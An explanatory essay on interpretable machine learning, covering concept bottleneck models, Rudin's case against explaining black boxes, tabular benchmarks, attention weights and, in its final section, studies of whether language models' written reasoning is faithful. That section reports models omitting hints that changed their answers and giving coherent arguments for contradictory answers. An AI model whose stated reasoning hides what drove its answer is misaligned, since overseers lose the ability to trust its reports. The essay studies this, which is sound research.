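In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem of naming concepts by choosing them in advance. One network, g, predicts concepts such as "bone spurs" from a knee x-ray. A second model, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone, so the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). The explanation is the list of predicted concepts. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that entry and get a new prediction.

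The researchers trained these models in three ways. They trained f on the true concepts in the independent version, on g's predictions in the sequential version, and together with g in the joint version. They used ten concepts for the x-rays and 112 for photographs of 200 bird species.

| Model | X-rays: typical error on a 0–3 scale | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
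| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays, but increased it by a few percentage points on birds. Correcting two concepts per x-ray cut the error to about 0.3. When the researchers gave each bird species a particular background in training and changed it for the test, the standard network got 62.7% of birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

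However, information can leak past the concepts. The network g outputs numbers, and f could treat a bone-spur value of 0.91 differently from 0.90. If the networks learn to use that small difference to encode which hospital took the x-ray, the explanation lists a bone spur while the prediction depends on the hospital. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that such leaks undermine the meaning of the concepts and the effect of correcting them. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the x-ray predictions slightly worse, probably because of leakage.

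A model can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong part of the input. In the bird data, all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so g could identify a species by its beak and then predict "black wings" without using the wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc methods to the first step and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The bottleneck makes the second step readable, but g is still a black box that needs its own explanation.

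Labelling every training image with concepts takes a lot of work. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method that converts one layer of an existing network into a bottleneck using concept labels for only a small subset of the images.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

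One problem with explaining a black box is fidelity, or how closely the explanation matches it. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. Even a perfect match in predictions doesn't mean that the explanation uses the same features. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

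Another objection is that explanations can leave out important detail. Rudin gives an example in which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog. The maps show where the network found evidence for each label but not how it used that evidence.

COMPAS also has practical problems. It uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error. The score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to allow for that.

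Finally, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must suffer. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who is

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- or of any age with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin also expects such models to exist because finite data usually allow many different models to predict about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one.

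The fidelity argument does not hold for all explanations. "You would have got the loan with £1,000 less debt" is exactly true if a query confirms it, even though it leaves out most of the model. SHAP's explanation of an additive model is also exact. The argument is much stronger against surrogates such as LIME's, which do make wrong predictions.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it also doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. A credit-scoring competition in 2018 is better evidence that interpretable models can compete with black boxes. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an additive model performed just as well and won a prize.

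### Replies to Rudin

The most common reply is that the claim about accuracy doesn't hold everywhere. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) accepts that complex models aren't always more accurate, but notes that they can be when the true relationship is complex and there are enough data to learn it. Images and text are the obvious cases. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but responds by pointing to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see which two patches matched without knowing what they have in common.

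A second reply is that many people have no choice of model. A defendant can't replace COMPAS, and a company may already depend on a large network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who favour self-explaining models, agree that post-hoc explanations may be the only option for an already trained model. COMPAS, though, would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle there is commercial. In response, Rudin suggests changing the law, either to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, less drastically, to make sellers report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

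Interpretable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, although CORELS did it for the Broward County data in under a minute. Someone also has to define meaningful features, and many organisations have nobody trained to do this. Rudin replies that this effort is a smaller burden than a flawed decision about someone's freedom or health, which is convincing for courts and hospitals but not for film recommendations.

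The reporting requirement seems the best of these proposals because it doesn't depend on an interpretable model always being good enough, and it forces developers to find out whether one is.

### Accuracy on tables

Recent results for tabular data mostly support Rudin, provided the interpretable model is good. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine alternatives. The boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large network trained in advance on many tables. The boosting machine processed data on 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

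That is one medical task, and wider comparisons are less one-sided. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 41 methods on 142 datasets. The table shows how often four of them beat the other methods:

| Method | Regression (44 datasets) | Classification (98 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pre-trained network) | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned and combined) | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Random forest (default settings) | 19.3% | 22.9% |
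| Linear model (tuned and combined) | 16.7% | 28.9% |

Linear models clearly lag behind, but the ranking includes no explainable boosting machine, so it gives little information about the best interpretable models. Interpretable models can differ a lot in performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently best at predicting numbers, but no method reliably led in classification.

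In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with pair terms against black boxes. It ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on 300 datasets. They also tested the models on regions of the data left out of training. On 40 datasets split this way, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, perhaps because smooth curves extend more sensibly into gaps in the training data.

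But their model gives every pair of features its own term. A table with 30 columns has 435 pairs, which is too many heat maps for a reader to study unless training shrinks most of the terms to zero. The model may therefore gain part of its accuracy by being harder to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models also struggle when the outcome depends on many features at once.

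For a new high-stakes model trained on tabular data, it makes sense to start with an explainable boosting machine and switch to a black box only if it is clearly better. Users still need training, because data scientists misread the plots of readable models too.

### Interpretable language models

Text is a harder test, because additive models and lists of rules can't hold a conversation. Chung-En Sun and colleagues adapted the bottleneck idea to text in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). Their text classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones. A fixed list of concepts can't represent everything needed to generate a sentence, so for text generation they added a second channel of unlabelled neurons and trained it not to carry information about the listed concepts. Koh and colleagues had suggested a similar safeguard in 2020. The safeguard makes the concepts more trustworthy,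 but much of what the model writes still comes from the unlabelled neurons.

Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in 2026, applies a similar design on a larger scale. It combines human-labelled concepts with concepts discovered in training, plus a remainder that belongs to no concept. The discovered concepts have the same weakness as those of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, since someone has to work out what each one means.

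In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small language model's internal connections to zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. This makes the models easier to explain, but an analyst still has to isolate the relevant parts for each task. The models also take far more computing power to train and run.

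### Attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different words using weights that add up to 1. Danilevsky and colleagues classify these weights as a self-explaining method, whereas Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, classify them as post-hoc. Both labels are defensible because the model computes the weights while predicting, but someone must interpret them afterwards as the importance of each word.

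Attention weights can be misleading as a measure of a word's importance because a word's contribution also depends on the information at its position. In a simplified model, the score is Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ is the attention weight of word i and vᵢ is the effect of the information at that position. A word with a weight of 0.7 and an effect of 0 contributes nothing, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and an effect of 5 contributes 0.5. Earlier layers also mix information from different words, so in "never fails", the information at the position of "fails" may include information from "never".

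In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights often correlated weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. They also found that replacing the weights with very different ones often gave almost the same prediction. They argued that if two sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can be the explanation.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the rest of the network produces the attention weights, so swapping them by hand creates a combination that the model would never produce. They instead managed to train whole models to have different weights, but these were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model, so the original weights contained information about the words. They also noted that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

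The reply shows that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the word with the largest weight is the most influential. Deleting the word and querying the model again would test that.

### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is appealing as a self-explanation because it is in plain language and the model uses it to produce the answer. But the model can also use the prompt directly, without mentioning it in the reasoning, which is equivalent to a side channel in a concept bottleneck model.

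Researchers can alter the prompt to test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether it appeared in the model's reasoning. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The other explanations seemed plausible but omitted the factor that had changed the answer.

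In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions without planting hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The low figure for Claude is compatible with Chen's result for the same model, because a model can be consistent and still omit what influenced it.

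These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The tests also used hints that a model can follow without intermediate steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR changed the hints so that a model had to work through several steps to use them. The reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. Stated reasoning is therefore most informative about tasks that a model can't do without writing the steps down. When a model could answer immediately, altering the prompt is a better test of what influenced the answer.
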